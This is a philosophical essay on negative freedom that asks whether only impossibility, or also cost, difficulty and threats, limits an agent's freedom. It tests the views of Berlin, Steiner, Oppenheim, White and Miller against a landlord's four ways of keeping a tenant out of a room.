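# Impossible or only costly: what counts as a limit on what an agent can do

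## The question and the terms it needs

Negative freedom is the absence of obstacles to action, usually obstacles that other people have put there. Political philosophers contrast it with positive freedom, which concerns whether people are in control of their own lives. Most writers on negative freedom accept this rough definition but disagree about when an obstacle takes a freedom away. Some hold that it must make the action impossible, while others think that making the action costly, difficult or risky can be enough. The disagreement matters because many laws leave the conduct they forbid possible and rely on the threat of punishment to deter it.

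### One room, four barriers

Suppose Ruth rents a flat in a building with a spare room on the ground floor, and the owner wants to keep her out of that room. He can go about it in four ways.

He can brick up the doorway. The room has no window, Ruth has no tools, and she cannot get in.

He can fit a lock with a four-digit combination and keep the combination secret. There are 10,000 possible combinations, so if Ruth needs five seconds to try each one, she will open the door within fourteen hours. She could open it in five seconds if her first guess happened to be right.

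He can leave the door wide open and charge her £500 whenever a camera films her inside.

Or he can leave the door open and hang up a sign that forbids entry, with no camera, no fine and nobody watching.

In which of these cases is Ruth unfree to enter? Almost everyone would say that the bricks make her unfree. Most would say that the sign leaves her free, since she can walk straight past it, although in one ordinary sense of "free" she isn't, because the owner doesn't allow her in. The lock and the fine are harder. If the lock makes her unfree, we have to explain how, since she can open it if she is patient. It is also hard to say that the fine leaves her free if she is a tenant who has £300 in the bank and would much rather spend fourteen hours at the lock.

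### Berlin's question and MacCallum's formula

The modern debate takes its vocabulary from *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin 1958), a lecture that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave in Oxford. Berlin's negative freedom concerns how far a person or group can do and be what they are able to do and be "without interference by other persons". Positive freedom concerns who or what controls the choice. People can have one without the other. For example, a despot who leaves his subjects alone over a wide area gives them a lot of negative freedom but no say in how he governs them.

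Berlin's question works well enough for the bricks. It helps less with the fine, because it is unclear whether someone who lets Ruth walk in and then fines her has interfered with her walking in.

MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, offered a way to locate that kind of uncertainty. He argued that there is one concept of freedom, not two, and that it always has three parts: an agent is free, or not free, *from* some preventing condition *to* do or become something. Speakers often leave a part out because the context supplies it. Even "free beer" fits, since the drinkers are free from the ordinary rules of the market to drink without paying. But the omission can hide a disagreement. In one of MacCallum's examples, no law stops Smith from leaving the country, but he may have promised someone that he would stay, his job may keep him, or he may not have the fare. Whether Smith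 is free to leave depends on which of these count as obstacles, which the word "free" alone doesn't determine.

In all four cases, the agent in the formula is Ruth and the action is entering the room. Only the middle term changes, from bricks to lock to fine to sign. So if two people agree about who Ruth is and what entering amounts to, but disagree about whether the fine makes her unfree, they must disagree about what counts as a constraint and so can fill the middle term.

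This disagreement exists within the negative tradition itself. *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett 2022) contrasts Thomas Hobbes, who saw liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion, with Jeremy Bentham, who saw it as the absence of coercion. A fine does not impede anyone's motion, but the threat of one can coerce people. For such cases, MacCallum advised asking what could justify a wider or narrower range of obstacles, instead of asking whose concept of freedom is right. That seems to be good advice here, where both sides are plainly talking about the same thing.

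Whether someone is free to do something is easy to confuse with whether they do it voluntarily or freely. Broadview Press' *Cans and Can'ts* (2011) retells a case that John Locke published in 1690. Some people carry a sleeping man into a room and lock the door. He wakes up with someone he has been wanting to see and is happy to stay. He stays voluntarily, but he is not free to leave. In Garnett's opposite case, a mugger demands a wallet and the victim gives it up. The victim was free to hand it over, because nothing prevented him, but he did not do it freely. The puzzle about Ruth concerns only what she is free to do, and it would be the same if she had never thought about the spare room.

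Theorists of negative freedom tend to define freedom by what people *might* want to do rather than what they actually want. If being free meant being able to do what one wants, a prisoner could become free by learning to want nothing outside the cell. The philosopher Hillel Steiner bases his case for the strictest view of obstacles on this point.

### What an obstacle does and where it comes from

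The middle term of MacCallum's formula raises two questions that writers on freedom have often treated as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised June 2026) separates them into the type and the source of a constraint. The type is what kind of obstacle it is, especially whether it blocks the action, penalises it or makes it harder. The source may be another person, nature or the agent herself.

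The four barriers differ in type. It is possible to hold the type fixed and vary the source. A landslide could seal the spare room as thoroughly as bricks do. Rust could make the door as slow to open as the combination lock does. If the room were full of wasps, going in would carry a cost that nobody had imposed. (The sign is an exception. It is hard to think of anything in nature that forbids entry without also making it harder or more unpleasant.)

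The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that calling some obstacles "external" adds to the confusion, because the word can describe where the obstacle is or where it came from. If the owner hypnotised Ruth into being terrified of the spare room, the obstacle would be in her head but its source would be the owner.

Since type and source are independent, a theorist can be generous about one and strict about the other. Friedrich Hayek and Steiner are the standard pair of examples. Hayek, the economist and liberal theorist, defines freedom as the absence of coercion. According to his definition, quoted in Hamowy's *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, coercion occurs when one man's actions serve another man's will, for the other man's purpose. The coerced man still has alternatives, so Hayek does not require impossibility. But he does require someone who means to bend another person to his will,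 which rules out obstacles that people create by accident or through the ordinary working of a market. Steiner counts any obstacle that comes from other agents' actions, intended or not, but only if it makes the obstructed action physically impossible.

Two more stories about the spare room show how far apart this puts them. In the first, builders repairing the corridor misread their plans and wall up the doorway without knowing there is a room behind it. For Steiner, Ruth is now unfree to enter. For Hayek, she has lost no freedom, because nobody was trying to make her do anything. In the second, the door is open, but the owner tells Ruth he will break her arm if she goes in, because he wants her to stay in the hall and take delivery of his parcels. This is coercion in Hayek's sense, and it takes away some of her freedom. For Steiner, she remains free to enter. She would lose freedom when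 the owner broke her arm, but the threat alone does not take any away. Each theorist counts a constraint that the other leaves out, so neither view is simply narrower.

Most negative theorists separate unfreedom from mere inability. For Berlin, a man who cannot jump more than ten feet in the air, or cannot read because he is blind, does not lack political freedom on that account. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person whom someone else has locked in a house is unfree to leave, whereas a person who is stuck behind a snow drift, or who locked the door and destroyed the key, is only unable to. Theorists disagree about how another person must be involved for an inability to count as unfreedom. On the causal view, which Steiner, Felix Oppenheim and Matthew Kramer hold, it is enough that the other person's action caused it. On the moral responsibility view, which David Miller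 and Kristján Kristjánsson defend, the other person must also be morally responsible for the obstacle. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, finds a weakness in each. The causal view lets a socialist and a libertarian agree on whether someone is unfree, but it does not explain why workers blocking a road make a driver unfree while a landslide only makes the driver unable to pass, when the driver is equally stuck. The responsibility view can explain this, but it requires people to settle a moral question before they can say who is unfree. Others, including G. A. Cohen and Philippe Van Parijs, give up the distinction and treat every inability as an unfreedom.

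Poverty is the most disputed case. Berlin wrote that poverty would not be a lack of freedom if it were like lameness, and that people speak of economic slavery only when they believe that human arrangements keep them poor. Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom*, went further and called freedom from necessity merely another name for power or wealth. Cohen replied that lacking money is not much like lameness, because it exposes people to interference by others. If someone tries to carry a jacket out of a shop without paying, the shopkeeper or the police will get in the way. Cohen seems right about this, at least where the goods are on the shelf and the customer lacks only the money to buy them.

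These distinctions don't separate the four barriers in Ruth's building, because the owner put up each one on purpose and nobody else is to blame. The causal view and the responsibility view therefore agree about where the barriers come from. If their defenders still disagree about the lock or the fine, they disagree about the type of barrier.

### One action and the total

So far the question has been about a specific freedom, the freedom to do one particular thing at a particular time. If Ruth starts on the lock at noon, she has about one chance in 830 of being inside a minute later, but she is certain to be inside by two o'clock the next morning. "Is she free to open the door?" is therefore a different question for each deadline, and the answer may differ too.

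Overall freedom is how much freedom a person has across all her possible actions. People have something like it in mind when they say that one country is freer than another. Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls saw little value in the idea and took talk of "more liberty" as shorthand for a list of particular liberties that matter for other reasons. Philosophers who take such talk literally have to say how to count a person's possible actions, whether some weigh more than others, and how to compare an action that is impossible with one that is only expensive.

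Gaining or losing the freedom to do one action need not make a person more or less free overall. MacCallum describes a small town where cars have the right of way over pedestrians everywhere. The town then introduces crosswalks, where cars must give way, and requires pedestrians to use them. Smith, who walks everywhere, has lost the legal freedom to cross where he likes, but he has gained the right of way within the crosswalks. The loss alone does not show whether he is now less free overall.

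The fine is an example of the opposite kind. Suppose Ruth has exactly £500 and a plane ticket costs £500. Nothing stops her from entering the room or from buying the ticket. But if she enters and the owner collects the fine, she can't buy the ticket. A theorist could hold that she is still free to do each of these things but that her overall freedom has shrunk, because a combination of actions that was open to her before no longer is.

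The two main positions differ on what type of obstacle can make a person unfree. On the strict test, an agent is unfree to do something only if other agents have made it impossible for her to do it. On a graded account, cost, difficulty or risk can limit her freedom to varying degrees, even if the action remains possible.

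## The strict test: only impossibility takes a freedom away

The strict test goes back to Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), in a passage that Garnett quotes, he defined liberty as the absence of "externall Impediments of motion". Walls and chains are impediments of this kind, but fear is not, because it is inside a person and does not block her way. Hobbes therefore wrote that "Feare, and Liberty are consistent", and held that people who obey the law out of fear were at liberty to disobey it.

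Hobbes also recognised a second sense of "liberty", in which subjects have liberty wherever the sovereign has laid down no rule. The sign on the door of Ruth's spare room takes away something like that. But modern defenders of the strict test have adopted the bodily sense, which Hobbes called corporal liberty.

His reason for leaving out fear is not quite good enough. Ruth's fear may be internal, but the owner's threat is external, and it isn't obvious why it should count for less than his bricks. Hillel Steiner gave an answer that does not depend on where the fear is.

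### Steiner's argument about threats and offers

Steiner (1975), in *Individual Liberty*, concluded that neither threats nor offers diminish anyone's liberty. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A threat or an offer changes how desirable an option is compared with the alternatives, and does nothing else to it.
2. How desirable an option is to someone depends on what she desires.
3. Whether someone is free to do something does not depend on what she desires.
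4. So neither a threat nor an offer takes away anyone's freedom to do anything.

Steiner thought that offers affect people in the same way as threats. Suppose going into the room is worth £20 to Ruth and staying out is worth nothing. Left alone, she goes in. If the owner threatens her with a £500 fine for going in, going in is worth minus £480, so staying out is better by £480. If he instead offers her £500 to stay out, going in is still worth £20 but staying out is worth £500, which is again better by £480. If that margin makes Ruth unfree when he threatens the fine, she must be just as unfree when he offers the money, and hardly anyone believes that an offer of £500 takes a freedom away.

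The fine would leave Ruth worse off than if the owner had done nothing, while the payment would leave her better off. Steiner used a similar comparison, with the normal course of events, to distinguish threats from offers. Such a comparison may help Ruth decide whether to resent the owner or thank him, but because it only covers how well off she would be, it doesn't explain how the fine could stop her from going in when the payment does not.

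The comparison also depends on what we take to be normal. If tenants have always used the room for free, a new £500 charge is a threat. If they have always paid £500, the charge is just the price, and a promise to waive it would be an offer. In both cases, Ruth can use the room and owes £500 if she does.

### Testing the premises

Most threats only make an option less desirable, but some make it impossible. Suppose the owner's threat frightens Ruth so badly that her legs give way. Another person has then made it impossible for her to walk in, so by Steiner's own test she is unfree. Or suppose a guard tells her that he will hold her back if she takes a step towards the door. If he is strong enough and means it, she can't get in, even before he touches her.

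Huseynli distinguishes preventive obstacles, which make an action impossible, from coercive ones, which attach significant costs to it. The guard is a preventive obstacle even though he makes threats. Steiner's argument is about threats to hurt people after they act, so neither case weakens it much.

The premise that desirability depends on desires seems safe for most purposes. A man with nowhere to sleep in January might break a shop window to get a night in a heated cell. The legal penalty is meant as a threat, but for him it is in effect an offer. If threats took freedom away and offers didn't, the same law would leave him free to break the window but make his neighbour unfree to do so, only because the two men want different things. Someone might object that certain things, such as death, are bad for people whatever they want. Steiner could then replace "desire" with "value" in the argument,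 but he would have to show that freedom does not depend on value either.

The argument relies mostly on the claim that an agent's freedom does not depend on her desires, often called preference neutrality. The usual argument for this claim resembles the case of the prisoner who learns to want nothing outside the cell. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a contented slave wants only what her master allows. If that made her free, her master could free his other slaves by teaching them to want less. We think of slavery as the opposite of freedom, so a definition that allows this must be wrong. Berlin compared becoming free in this way to curing the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg.

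Some theorists of positive freedom accept that a slave becomes freer by giving up the desires he cannot satisfy, a view they share with ascetics, Stoics and Buddhist sages. But people often give up their desires because others have shut them in, and some only pretend to themselves that they no longer want what they have lost. Giving up desires may help a slave live with slavery, but counting it as a gain in freedom is a poor way to measure what the master has done.

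Costella (2024), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, defends a role for preferences on different grounds. If we rank people's freedom by their preferences, we risk treating someone who has adapted to a bad situation as freer. Others had suggested avoiding this by counting only reasonable preferences, but Costella thinks no remedy is needed. She argues that a person's all-things-considered preferences still reflect whether having an option contributes to the value that freedom has for her self-expression. Perhaps, then, the slave's preferences would still reflect the options she lacks. But this argument is about how to rank amounts of freedom, and it gives us little reason to say that she is free to walk through a gate her master has locked.

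Even if we accept the contented slave example, it doesn't prove as much as Steiner needs. It shows only that a person's freedom doesn't depend on that person's own desires, so freedom could still depend on what people *typically* want, or on what it would be rational to want. If it depends on what people typically want, the slave can't free herself by changing her mind, because most people would still want to leave. A defender of a graded account could likewise say that the fine makes Ruth less free because most people would hate to lose £500, and that the threat of a cell makes the homeless man less free too, whatever he thinks of cells. To rule this out, Steiner needs the stronger claim that freedom does not depend on anybody's desires or values.

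### Why its defenders call the view pure

The argument for the stronger claim is mostly about what a definition of freedom is for. Defenders of the strict test call their view the pure negative conception. Views that refer to people's beliefs, desires or values, even if only those of a typical person, are "impure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies Oppenheim's and David Miller's views as impure.

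Carter and Kramer (2008), in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*, state the general form of the pure view, on which a person is unfree to do something if and only if the conduct or dispositions of other people prevent him from doing it. This definition does not depend on value judgments. Someone can be free or unfree to do anything, however wicked or pointless, and any prevention counts as a constraint.

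A burglar in prison is therefore unfree both to visit his mother and to burgle houses, whether or not he deserved his sentence. John Locke would have disagreed about at least some cases, since he wrote that a barrier which keeps us only from bogs and precipices hardly deserves the name of confinement. For a pure theorist, a walker who can't get past a farmer's fence is unfree to walk into the bog behind it, though this is probably a good thing.

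The strict test lets people who disagree about values agree on who is unfree. Two people who dispute whether the burglar's sentence is just can still agree on which actions the prison prevents, and then argue about whether he should be able to do them. If the definition referred to what rational people want, they would have to settle that before they could agree on whether he is unfree.

When a city charges drivers £10 to enter the centre, the strict theorist decides whether the charge limits their freedom by asking only whether it makes it impossible for anyone to drive in. People can check this whatever they think of the traffic policy. If the answer depended instead on how much a reasonable person would mind paying £10, people who disagree about traffic policy would probably disagree about this as well.

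This is a real advantage, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that the charge limits freedom. She can agree that the cars get through but deny that this settles the matter. Steiner himself wrote in his later book *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that philosophers have no authority to tell others which conception of liberty to use, and can only indicate which intuitions are consistent with each other. A contribution to the *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* objects that he breaks this rule by stating it, since a ruling on what philosophers may do is more than a report about consistency.

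Consistency alone is no reason to prefer the strict test, because a view that refers to typical desires can also be consistent. The case for the strict test has to rest on how useful it is to have facts about freedom that people can agree on before they argue about politics. That is a good reason for a social scientist who wants to compare countries, but it may be less compelling to a citizen who wants to know what is wrong with a threat.

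### Impossible given what?

So far "impossible" has passed without explanation, but an action is only ever impossible relative to something.

The strict test has to count some actions as impossible even though the laws of nature allow them. A person could walk through the place where an owner has built a brick wall, so long as somebody took the bricks away first. If an obstacle removed a freedom only by making an action physically impossible for anyone, with any equipment, hardly anything people do to each other would count. Even a prisoner locked in a cell would be free to leave, because he could walk out if he had a cutting torch.

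The sensible alternative is to judge what is impossible for an agent given her actual abilities and the resources she has to hand. Ruth has no tools, so the bricks make it impossible for her to enter, but she could get in with a sledgehammer. The owner could therefore make her unfree to enter by confiscating a sledgehammer as well as by building a wall.

But holding her abilities fixed leaves open whether an obstacle makes her unfree to enter when she was already unable to. Suppose Ruth broke her leg yesterday and cannot get downstairs, and the owner then bricks up the doorway. According to the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, an agent is free to do what she is able to do, and unfree to do what she could have done if other people hadn't prevented it. Ruth is then neither free nor unfree to enter today, because she can't enter but couldn't have done so without the bricks either.

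Steiner allows only two answers, free or unfree, so before the bricks went up he would have called Ruth free to enter a room she couldn't reach. This sounds strange, but it has some merit if part of what people value in freedom is how others treat them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people may object to a law that forbids something they were unable to do anyway.

Finally, whether something is impossible can depend on how much time the agent has. Garnett describes someone who could go to the park or the beach today, but not both, because they lie far from home in opposite directions. With a week, he could easily do both.

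The same is true of Ruth's bricks, once her leg has healed. She can't get through them in the next five minutes. But suppose a shop down the road sells sledgehammers for £30, and nobody would stop her from using one. Then she can be in the room by tomorrow evening if she spends £30 and an afternoon on the wall. If she has a day, the lock only delays her, but she needs five seconds to try a single combination, so it is impossible for her to open the door within four seconds.

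So the same barrier can make an action impossible or only harder, depending on the deadline and on what the agent could fetch in time. The strict test can still usually give a definite answer if we describe the action fully, including its time and circumstances. But we can't classify barriers on their own as preventing an action or only making it harder. A theorist who says that bricks take away freedom and locks do not is assuming a deadline, perhaps without noticing.

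### What other people would do if she tried

Whether an action is possible can also depend on what other people are ready to do. When the guard stands by the open door, nobody is touching Ruth and nothing blocks her way. She still can't get in, because he would hold her back if she tried. The word "dispositions" in Carter and Kramer's definition covers his readiness to stop her.

To know whether Ruth is free, then, we have to ask what would happen if she tried. The political scientist Keith Dowding and the philosopher Martin van Hees saw a difficulty here for the claim that freedom does not depend on desires. In *Counterfactual success and negative freedom* (2007), they argue that a preference-free conception of freedom has counterintuitive problems of its own. Carter and Kramer take the paper's central claim to be that pure negative theories must let a person's preferences, in themselves,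 help to determine her freedom.

A variation on the guard example shows how this could happen. Suppose the owner posts the guard only when he hears that a tenant wants to use the room. Ruth has no interest in it, so there is no guard and she could walk in. If she became interested, the guard would be there and she could not. So what she is free to do seems to depend on what she wants. She could even regain her freedom by losing interest, which is uncomfortably close to the case of the contented slave.

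In reply, Carter and Kramer distinguish two ways in which freedom can depend on preferences. Roughly, the dependence is direct if a change in what Ruth wants would by itself change what she is free to do. It is indirect if the change in her wants affects her freedom by leading other people to behave differently. They hold that only direct dependence is objectionable, and that indirect dependence is unavoidable. In the story about the room, the guard stops Ruth, so the dependence is indirect. In the story about the slave, she changes her mind and the gate stays locked, so calling her free would make her freedom depend directly on what she wants.

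This seems right. A man who wants to rob banks is more likely to end up in prison than one who doesn't, and nobody concludes that freedom is a matter of what people want. But it doesn't settle whether Ruth is free to enter the room when she has no interest in it and the owner stands ready to post a guard the moment she does. If she is, a master can make a slave free by leaving the gate open for as long as the slave has no wish to go through it. A strict theorist would do better to say that the owner's readiness already prevents Ruth from entering. The drawback is that her freedom then depends on what the owner would do in a situation that may never arise, which can be hard to find out.

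How much hidden dispositions matter depends on what the definition is for. Dowding and van Hees (2008), in *Counterfactual success again*, want a conception of freedom that will eventually make it possible to compare the freedom of groups within a society, and of different societies. Anyone with that aim has to worry about hidden dispositions more than someone who only wants to know whether freedom and desire are separate ideas.

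### Laws that deter

A more familiar objection is that if only impossibility takes a freedom away, a law against tax evasion or speeding takes no freedom from the people who obey it, because the law only deters them.

Steiner accepts this and treats "Your money or your life!" like the owner's threat to break Ruth's arm. Neither threat takes away any freedom until someone carries it out. By the same reasoning, a criminal law restricts freedom when the police drag someone off or a guard locks a cell, not when parliament passes it.

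This reply runs into trouble when a threat works well. Suppose two countries ban the same newspaper and threaten its readers with ten years in prison. In one, everyone is too terrified to read the paper, so the prisons are empty. In the other, people are braver, and 5,000 readers go to prison. On Steiner's view, the ban has taken freedom from 5,000 people in the braver country and from nobody in the terrified one. So a government that was frightening enough could enforce any ban without reducing anyone's freedom.

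Garnett presses a similar point about an enslaved person who acts under coercion much of the time. He argues that any plausible negative account should let us infer that such a person lacks a substantial degree of freedom. Steiner can reply that real slaves also face chains and locked gates, which the strict test does count. He can also say that the slave acts unfreely when she obeys, even though she was free to disobey, and that this is what we find so objectionable. But it is strange for a theory of liberty to count someone as a free person when her every act is coerced.

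Most defenders of the strict test now agree that Steiner went too far here. They reply that a threat removes the freedom to do certain things together, such as keep the wallet and stay unhurt. They can say this and still accept his premises, which concern the freedom to do one particular thing and don't imply that a threat leaves a person's overall freedom unchanged.

### The four barriers

The strict test gives fairly clear answers for Ruth's building once we specify the deadline and her equipment. If she has no tools and can't get any, the bricks make her unfree to enter.

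The combination lock leaves her free to get inside by two o'clock the next morning, but not within four seconds. Deadlines between these are harder to judge. In one minute she can try twelve combinations, which gives her about one chance in 830 of opening the door. Since it is physically possible for her to get in, a plain reading of the test counts her as free to do so within the minute. It also implies that she would be no freer to do so if the owner told her the combination.

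The fine leaves Ruth free to enter, even though she has only £300 in the bank, because the owner asks for his £500 after she has been in the room. Suppose he replaced the camera with a turnstile that she could not climb over, and it took the £500 before letting her in. Ruth would then be unfree to enter, while a neighbour with £600 would be free. Under the strict test, therefore, a price takes away the freedom of someone who can't pay it, but a penalty of the same size does not.

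The sign also leaves Ruth free under this test, as most people would have said at the start. But the test gives the same result for the sign and the fine, because she can walk through the door in both cases, even though with the fine she will owe £500 when she comes out.

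## Graded accounts: cost and difficulty as limits in themselves

Most people see a difference between the fine and the sign, and graded accounts try to explain it by counting costs. Miller (1983), in *Constraints on freedom*, compares two men. The first is in a cage ten feet square. The second is standing in a ten-foot square marked on the ground, and he has good evidence that a gunman will shoot him moments after he steps out. On the strict test, only the first man is unfree to leave his square. Miller thought this showed a flaw in the test. Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, quotes the example to defend the test against it, but he agrees that the threat matters to the second man's freedom.

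If the threat of being shot counts as a limit on what a person can do, we have to say whether a £500 fine, a £1 fine or an unpleasant smell in the corridor also counts. Some writers set a threshold and say that a cost below it leaves a person entirely free. Others say that every cost limits freedom to some degree.

### How easy or difficult each possibility is

Isaiah Berlin's account is in a footnote to *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He imagines someone in a totalitarian state who betrays a friend under threat of torture. This person made a choice, since he could in theory have accepted the torture, but he can reasonably say that he did not act freely. Berlin concluded that the mere existence of alternatives is not enough. He thought that the extent of a person's freedom seems to depend on:

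- how many possibilities are open to him;
- how easy or difficult each of them is to realise;
- how important they are, compared with each other, in his plan of life;
- how far deliberate human acts open or close them;
- what value he and the general sentiment of his society put on them.

The second item has no threshold. If a possibility becomes slightly harder to realise, it adds slightly less to the person's freedom. The source of the difficulty doesn't matter here, because the fourth item covers deliberate human acts separately. A steep hill and a locked gate can both make it harder to reach the next village, but only the gate also counts under the fourth item.

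Berlin's list measures how much freedom a person has, not whether he is unfree to do one particular thing. Berlin gave no formula for combining its five magnitudes. He said that we have to "integrate" them into a conclusion that will never be precise or indisputable, and he suspected that there may be no single scale for them. He still thought there were valid reasons to say that the average Swede of his day was a good deal freer than the average Romanian. This is easy to believe, but the two countries differed in so many ways that almost any sensible list would have given the same answer.

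It is also unclear whether "difficult" covers the fine. Opening the combination lock is difficult, but walking through an open door and being billed for it is only expensive. The torture example suggests that Berlin would have counted penalties, but there he is discussing whether someone acted freely, not what that person was free to do.

### Oppenheim's practical impossibility

Felix Oppenheim wanted freedom to be an empirical concept, so that a social scientist could determine by observation who is unfree. Carter (2015), in *Conte e Oppenheim sull'impossibilità normativa ed empirica*, explains that for Oppenheim, one agent makes another unfree to do something if the first makes it physically or practically impossible for the second. Jumping across a motorway, for example, is physically impossible. An action is practically impossible when it is physically possible but too costly, painful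 or difficult for the agent. A prisoner under torture can physically keep silent, but Oppenheim considers it practically impossible for him not to confess, so his torturers make him unfree to stay silent.

Punishment is one way to make an action practically impossible. A ban alone takes away no freedom on this account, because a rule that nobody enforces isn't an empirical obstacle. Oppenheim treated punishability as a matter of statistics. Conduct is punishable to the extent that the authorities actually punish it, and how free someone is to do a forbidden thing depends on the probability of punishment. Suppose the police catch one speeding driver in a thousand on one road and one in two on another. Drivers are then freer to speed on the first road, even if the law and the fine are the same on both.

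This seems a useful way to get degrees of freedom, because we can count prosecutions without deciding how much drivers ought to mind them. But the probability of a penalty doesn't measure its size. On Carter's reading of the account, punishability is sufficient for unfreedom, so a £1 fine that the authorities always collected would make an action practically impossible, which it plainly doesn't. Oppenheim can exclude small penalties by requiring the cost to be "too" high for the agent, but then he needs a threshold, which the statistics don't provide.

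Threats that deter everyone raise another difficulty. In the country where everyone is too frightened to read the banned newspaper, there are no readers, so the proportion of readers whom the police punish is undefined. Oppenheim would have to ask what the police would do if somebody read it, which nobody can find out by counting prosecutions.

### Eligible options

Stanley Benn and William Weinstein argued in 1971 that a person can be unfree to do something because it is no longer an eligible option, meaning one that a reasonable person could be expected to choose. For example, someone facing a mugger can physically keep his wallet, but nobody could reasonably expect him to.

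D. M. White's *Negative Liberty* (1970) had used the same word a year earlier. White held that a person is unfree to do something only if it is impossible for him or in some measure not eligible. An action is not eligible if its unattractive features outweigh or balance its attractive ones. A $5,000 fine makes fraud less attractive, but a fraud that brings in $10,000 would probably still be eligible, so the fraudster would remain free to commit it.

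An action can also fail to be eligible without anyone being unfree to do it. White's example is a man who doesn't go for a stroll on a chilly evening because he would catch cold. He is not unfree to go, since catching cold is a natural consequence. In the central cases of unfreedom, other people deliberately attach the unattractive consequence to make the action not worth doing. White was less strict about governments, whose measures can take away freedom even when their effects are unintended.

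White also thought that some losses of freedom are more significant than others. The death penalty significantly deprives people of the freedom to commit murder. A $1,000 fine for murder would not, but the same fine for parking in a certain spot would probably be a significant deprivation. Impossibility is the most significant deprivation. So White's account has a threshold, with degrees above it. The threshold and the degrees don't fit together perfectly, because White also said that a mild threat takes away a little freedom. Such a threat often leaves the action eligible, and by White's own test the person is then still free to do it.

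The main difference is that White did the weighing by the agent's own values, while Benn and Weinstein used the judgment of a reasonable chooser.

### Obstacles of any size

Miller did not need a threshold, because he held that an obstacle of any size can constrain freedom if someone is morally responsible for it. People are responsible in this sense when they owe a justification for the obstacle. They are liable to blame if they cannot give one, but they are responsible either way. A judge who sends a burglar to prison therefore makes him unfree, even if the sentence is justified.

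In *On Freedom and Constraints*, Brookes (2025) retells six cases that Miller used to explain this. In each, a man is in his room when the door shuts, and he can't get out.

1. Someone pushes the door shut in order to confine him.
2. Someone closes the door without checking whether anyone is inside.
3. The wind blows the door shut. A man whose job is to check the rooms at seven o'clock goes off on a private errand instead.
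4. The wind blows the door shut. At half past six the man inside calls to a passer-by, who knows about the seven o'clock check but is busy and ignores him.
5. The man whose job is to check the room looks round it and closes the door, but the other man is hiding in a cupboard.
6. The wind blows the door shut, nobody has the job of checking the rooms, and nobody is within earshot.

Miller thought that other people make the man unfree in the first three cases but not in the last three. Oppenheim (1985), in *'Constraints on freedom' as a descriptive concept*, disagreed about two of the cases. He held that the man in the cupboard is unfree, because someone's action directly caused his confinement, but that the man nobody came to check on is not, because failing to help is not an act of prevention.

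The door is equally shut in all six cases, so they are about where an obstacle comes from. Miller's account is distinctive because it uses the same test to decide how strong an obstacle has to be. Any obstacle that somebody has to justify, however slight, constrains freedom. A £1 fine needs a justification, so it is a constraint, just as the gunman's threat is.

Kristjánsson (1996), in *Social Freedom*, accepted the general idea but wanted a clearer account of when people owe a justification. According to the definition that Brookes quotes, someone is responsible for leaving an obstacle in place if there is an objective reason why we could expect him, as a normal and reasonable person, to remove it. The reason must be minimally plausible, but other reasons can override it very easily. Suppose a caretaker leaves a heavy crate in front of a tenant's door because he has hurt his back. We could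 expect a caretaker to move crates, so he is responsible for the obstacle, even though his injury is a good excuse.

Kristjánsson denied that the freedom to do a particular thing comes in degrees, so he would not say that the crate makes the tenant a little less free and that a wall would make her much less free. He therefore fits awkwardly among graded theorists, because he counts small costs as limits but gives them no less weight than large ones.

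Schmidt objects to this with the example of a monopolist who raises his price by 50p in one case and by £100,000 in another. If the monopolist is morally responsible for both increases, Kristjánsson has to call both constraints and cannot say that the second constrains customers more. Kristjánsson could say that the second increase needs a much better justification, but the natural explanation for this is that it limits what customers can do more than the first does. It would be simpler to keep Miller's test for which obstacles count and add, with Berlin, that harder obstacles count for more.

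### What the accounts say about Ruth's room

Suppose Ruth has no tools, no deadline and £300 in the bank. Going into the room is worth £20 to her, the camera never fails, and the owner always collects his fine. The accounts then imply roughly these answers.

| What counts as a limit | Bricks | Combination lock | £500 fine | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, in any amount | Closed | Open, but harder | Open, but harder if a penalty is a difficulty | Open |
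| Physical or practical impossibility | Unfree | Unfree if hours of work are too difficult | Unfree | Free |
| Not eligible by her own values | Unfree | Unfree, unless she puts a very low value on her time | Unfree | Free, unless she minds disobeying |
| Not eligible for a reasonable chooser | Unfree | Probably unfree | Unfree | Free |
| Any obstacle for which someone is responsible | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree | Free, if a sign is not an obstacle |

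On average, Ruth will find the combination in about seven hours. The visit is worth £20, so trying is worthwhile only if she values her time at less than £3 an hour. For most people, entering is therefore not eligible on White's account. The owner fitted the lock to bring this about, so the lock makes them unfree.

White held that a prohibition alone never makes anyone unfree. If a civil servant doesn't value his job and faces no other penalty, he is free to make a forbidden public statement. But for people who dislike breaking rules, disobedience is itself a cost. If Ruth is one of them, the sign could make her unfree to enter while leaving a less scrupulous neighbour free.

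On the responsibility view, the owner is clearly answerable for the sign, but it is less clear whether the sign is an obstacle. Schmidt similarly asks whether someone who smells unpleasant interferes with your sitting on a park bench if he sits down next to you and you enjoy the bench less. Someone who counts only obstacles above a certain size could say that the smell isn't bad enough to matter. Miller and Kristjánsson can't, because they count obstacles of any size, so they need another way to tell an obstacle from a mere annoyance.

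Apart from these doubtful cases, the accounts distinguish the fine from the sign, as most people would. Most do so by classing the fine with the bricks, so they still need degrees to explain why the bricks seem worse.

### Where a cost becomes unfreedom

Suppose the owner starts with a fine of one penny and adds a penny every day. After nearly fifty years the fine is £180, and Ruth stopped going in long ago. On which day did she become unfree to enter?

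On White's account, Ruth stops being free to enter on day 2,000, when the fine reaches the £20 that the visit is worth to her. This cutoff is not arbitrary, because the visit stops being worthwhile then. But the account has the odd consequence that a tenant can remain free to enter because she cares more about the room. Suppose another tenant's father left his letters there, so that going in is worth £600 to her. She would still go in if the fine were £500, so on White's account she is free to enter, even though she will lose £500, while Ruth, who hardly cares about the room, is not.

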